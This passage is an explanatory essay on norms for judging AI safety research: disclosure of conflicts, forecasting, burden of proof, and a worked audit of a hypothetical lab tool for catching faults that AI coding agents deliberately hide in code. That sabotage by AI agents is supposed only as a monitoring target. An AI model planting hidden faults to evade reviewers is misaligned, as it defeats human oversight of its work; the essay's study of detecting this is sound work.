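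Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers helped people guess the value of a jar of coins, and some advisers earned more when the guesses were high. Those who had to disclose this gave more inflated advice than those who didn't, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. Their listeners didn't discount the advice enough. Readers of a researcher's essay may likewise not know how much to discount its claims when the researcher discloses owning shares in the company.

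Outsiders need to know about more than money. Ngo thinks the alignment community wrongly treats charitable donations as evidence of trustworthiness, since generosity is different from integrity. He gives more weight to whether a person has criticised the powerful when few others did. People may trust a company partly because its thoughtful employees never criticise it, without realising that those employees wouldn't criticise any employer.

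### Rival hypotheses and scored forecasts

Intelligence agencies advise analysts to use Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method for checking each piece of evidence against several explanations. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, compared analysts who had just learned it with untrained analysts from the same cohort. The trained analysts gave less consistent probabilities and were marginally less accurate. This is only weak evidence against the norm of maintaining several views, because spending an hour with a grid of hypotheses is very different from developing a rival view over several years.

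*Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* criticises agencies for adopting such methods without testing them rigorously. It uses "goodness heuristic" to mean acting on an idea because it seems good, and recommends that separate groups of researchers compete to find out which methods work. The same criticism applies to norms for judging AI research, nearly all of which sound sensible.

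In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) describes a version of this with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Neither group moved much towards the other, and the participants expected one of the best questions to close only about one percentage point of the gap. The exercise did show that most of their disagreement wasn't about anything they expected to learn soon, which an ordinary debate might have hidden.

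Scoring forecasts has better support. In a large forecasting tournament funded by IARPA, Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned some people to about an hour of training in probability. Over four years, the trained forecasters were 6% to 11% more accurate than the untrained ones. Scopelliti, Symborski and colleagues also report medium to large effects from a single training session on common biases in *Debiasing Decisions*. However, Larrick (2004) concludes in *Debiasing* that incentives and accountability have limited success if people don't know how to reason better.

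The 2024 review lists what successful training needs, including plenty of practice, a clear measure of success and feedback on the task. Hiring managers often lack this feedback because they never learn how rejected applicants would have done. People who judge research programmes lack it too. Scored forecasts can therefore teach a laboratory to predict rivals' release dates, but not to judge whether its own work makes the world better off.

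Simple rules have beaten expert judgement in other fields. The review describes an analysis of over 100,000 American bail decisions, in which a model that used only a defendant's age and record of missed court appearances predicted future missed appearances better than the judges did. Researchers could check that model against what defendants later did, but no such record exists for rules such as "choose as if for many people". There also seem to be no tests of whether making rough estimates, publishing cruxes or applying equal standards leads anyone to choose better AI research.

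### What the norms can cost

Putting a number on a guess can make it look like a measurement. A laboratory that writes "+100 researcher-months" may forget a week later that it made up every input, and its readers may forget too. Giving a range helps, although a biased person can also choose a convenient range. It is often more useful to say which guess would have to be wrong for the answer to change sign, because critics then know which guess to check.

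Norms that require sacrifice put the people who follow them at a disadvantage. Kulveit, whose group withheld its ideas about language models and then had trouble raising money, told Ngo that most people can't keep this up. He said that when people's income and status depend on a kind of work, they usually come to believe the work is harmless or even helpful, and being intelligent only helps them find better justifications. He would rather change the incentives. Ngo answered that he mainly hopes to influence a few leaders, because if they behave very well, others can improve more easily. Both could be right, but if Kulveit is, a norm without financial incentives to follow it will mostly affect people who were already careful.

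### Who has to make the case?

People who accept all seven norms can still disagree about what to do when the evidence is unclear. In its first paper, a 2021 description of an early AI assistant, Anthropic held that researchers who hold back should justify doing so. It wrote that if researchers can address a problem directly, "one needs a good excuse for not doing so", and that the lack of general and highly capable AI had been such an excuse in the past.

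Ngo quotes this passage and disagrees. He points out that Anthropic invented an assistant to have something to train, rather than improving the behaviour of an existing one. He also thinks the alignment community has lost any moral right to pursue plans based mainly on predictions about their large-scale effects. In his view, the burden of proof is on the people who want to go ahead, and few of their arguments could meet it.

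Anthropic and Ngo are partly answering different questions. The 2021 paper argued that work on capable models is more relevant than narrow or theoretical work. A team might owe its colleagues a reason for avoiding the real problem, but it might also owe everyone else a reason to think that working on that problem is safe. If relevance were the only standard, any project that was direct enough would pass, however dangerous it was.

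Hendrycks and Mazeika explain how a heavy burden of proof could block useful work. If researchers had to show how their project would directly prevent a disaster, they couldn't justify making safety features cheaper or giving operators fewer false alarms to ignore. Such work makes accidents less likely without fixing any particular failure. They base this on other industries, where accidents usually have many interacting causes. Their objection is about proving a benefit, though, so a funder could accept indirect benefits while still asking for strong evidence that a project does little harm.

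The right burden of proof depends on the size of the possible harm. Suppose, for example, that 100 projects apply for approval. Of these, 80 would each gain 10 researcher-months for alignment, and 20 would each do harm. A strict reviewer approves 48 of the good projects and 2 of the harmful ones. A lenient reviewer approves all 80 good projects and 10 harmful ones.

| Loss from each harmful project, in researcher-months | Result with the strict reviewer | Result with the lenient reviewer |
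|---|---|---|
| 20 | +440 | +600 |
| 40 | +400 | +400 |
| 100 | +280 | −200 |

It therefore makes sense to require little justification for a project that tests whether existing models flatter people, and a great deal for one that makes the world's strongest model stronger. Critics who want to stop the first project should also be able to describe how it could do serious harm. People still disagree about who should estimate the possible harm, since that estimate determines how much justification is needed.

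### Auditing one programme

Suppose a lab wants to train a model to find faults that AI agents have deliberately hidden in code. Three researchers would need ten months to build it. Reviewers could use the model to catch sabotage, but the lab's coding team could also use its criticisms to train stronger agents.

In its first draft of the case, the laboratory claims that the tool will help people trust code written by AI. It also claims that the tool adds almost nothing to capabilities, because many companies are building code checkers, and that the laboratory will stop if the work becomes dangerous.

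The audit begins with what would happen without the project, which the draft leaves out. The three researchers would do other alignment work, so the tool has to be worth more than 30 researcher-months. The laboratory then estimates the benefit at 300 researcher-months, because about 100 people check agents' code and the tool would save each of them three months. It guesses that stronger coding agents would bring dangerous AI forward by 0.2 months, or six days. If the alignment field does 500 researcher-months of work each month, it would lose 100 researcher-months.

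The next step is to apply the same standard to both effects, using the net-effect formula from earlier. Because so many companies are building code checkers, the draft assumed only a 10% chance that nobody else would have caused the harm. But it took full credit for the benefit, which gave 300 − 0.1 × 100 = +290. If those companies would have caught sabotage too, the chance is 10% for both effects:

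0.1 × 300 − 0.1 × 100 − 30 = −10

The draft fails at this point, so the laboratory has to find out what the other companies are doing. It learns that their tools check for ordinary mistakes but not for faults hidden on purpose. It now puts the chance that nobody else would have produced the benefit at 60%, with a range of 40% to 80%. For the harm, it guesses 50%, with a range of 20% to 80%.

The laboratory considers the opposite by asking its staff what they would say if a company they distrusted had made the same case. They immediately answer that the company's coding team would be using the tool within a week. The laboratory therefore changes the project so that only people who check agents' work may use the tool, and nobody may train a model on its output. It estimates that this would reduce the speed-up from six days to about one.

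| Version of the project | Central guesses | Every guess unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Coding team may use the tool | 0.6 × 300 − 0.5 × 100 − 30 = +100 | 0.4 × 200 − 0.8 × 200 − 30 = −110 |
| Only checkers may use it | 0.6 × 300 − 0.5 × 20 − 30 = +140 | 0.4 × 200 − 0.8 × 50 − 30 = +10 |

The laboratory's rule is not to build anything that could train stronger agents unless the case for building it holds even when every guess is unfavourable. The open version breaks this rule, and the restricted version narrowly satisfies it. The totals may suggest false precision, but the plus and minus signs alone show that the result depends almost entirely on the restriction.

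One researcher keeps a competing view developed by writing the best case against the project and updating it as the work proceeds. The case starts from Soares's argument about serial time, which implies that the months code checkers save may not make up for even one lost day.

The promise to stop "if the work becomes dangerous" fails because nobody could say when it applied. The laboratory replaces it with a test. An outside team will hide faults in new code, and the tool must find at least 60% of them by 30 June. The project also ends if another company releases a tool that does the same job, because the benefit would no longer depend on this project. The laboratory records a 75% forecast of passing and seals it. The usual score for such a forecast is its squared error, which will be 0.06 if the tool passes and 0.56 if it doesn't. The laboratory can't learn much from one score, but if it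 does this for every project, it will learn how far to trust its own forecasts.

Finally, the laboratory discloses that the project's leader owns shares in the company and expects a promotion if the tool works. Before approving the project, it hires two outside reviewers for a fixed fee. One checks AI-written code for a living and the other has often criticised the company. Both write down their estimates before seeing the laboratory's.

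The critic thinks the speed-up could be as much as five days even with the restriction, because companies tend to relax such restrictions when they become expensive, as Anthropic did with its commitments to pause. That raises the largest plausible loss from 50 to about 83 researcher-months and changes the +10 in the table to −17, so the project no longer satisfies the rule. The laboratory responds by letting the outside team run the tool on its own computers, where the coding team can't reach it. The critic then accepts three days as the upper limit, which restores the +10, and the laboratory approves the project until 30 June.
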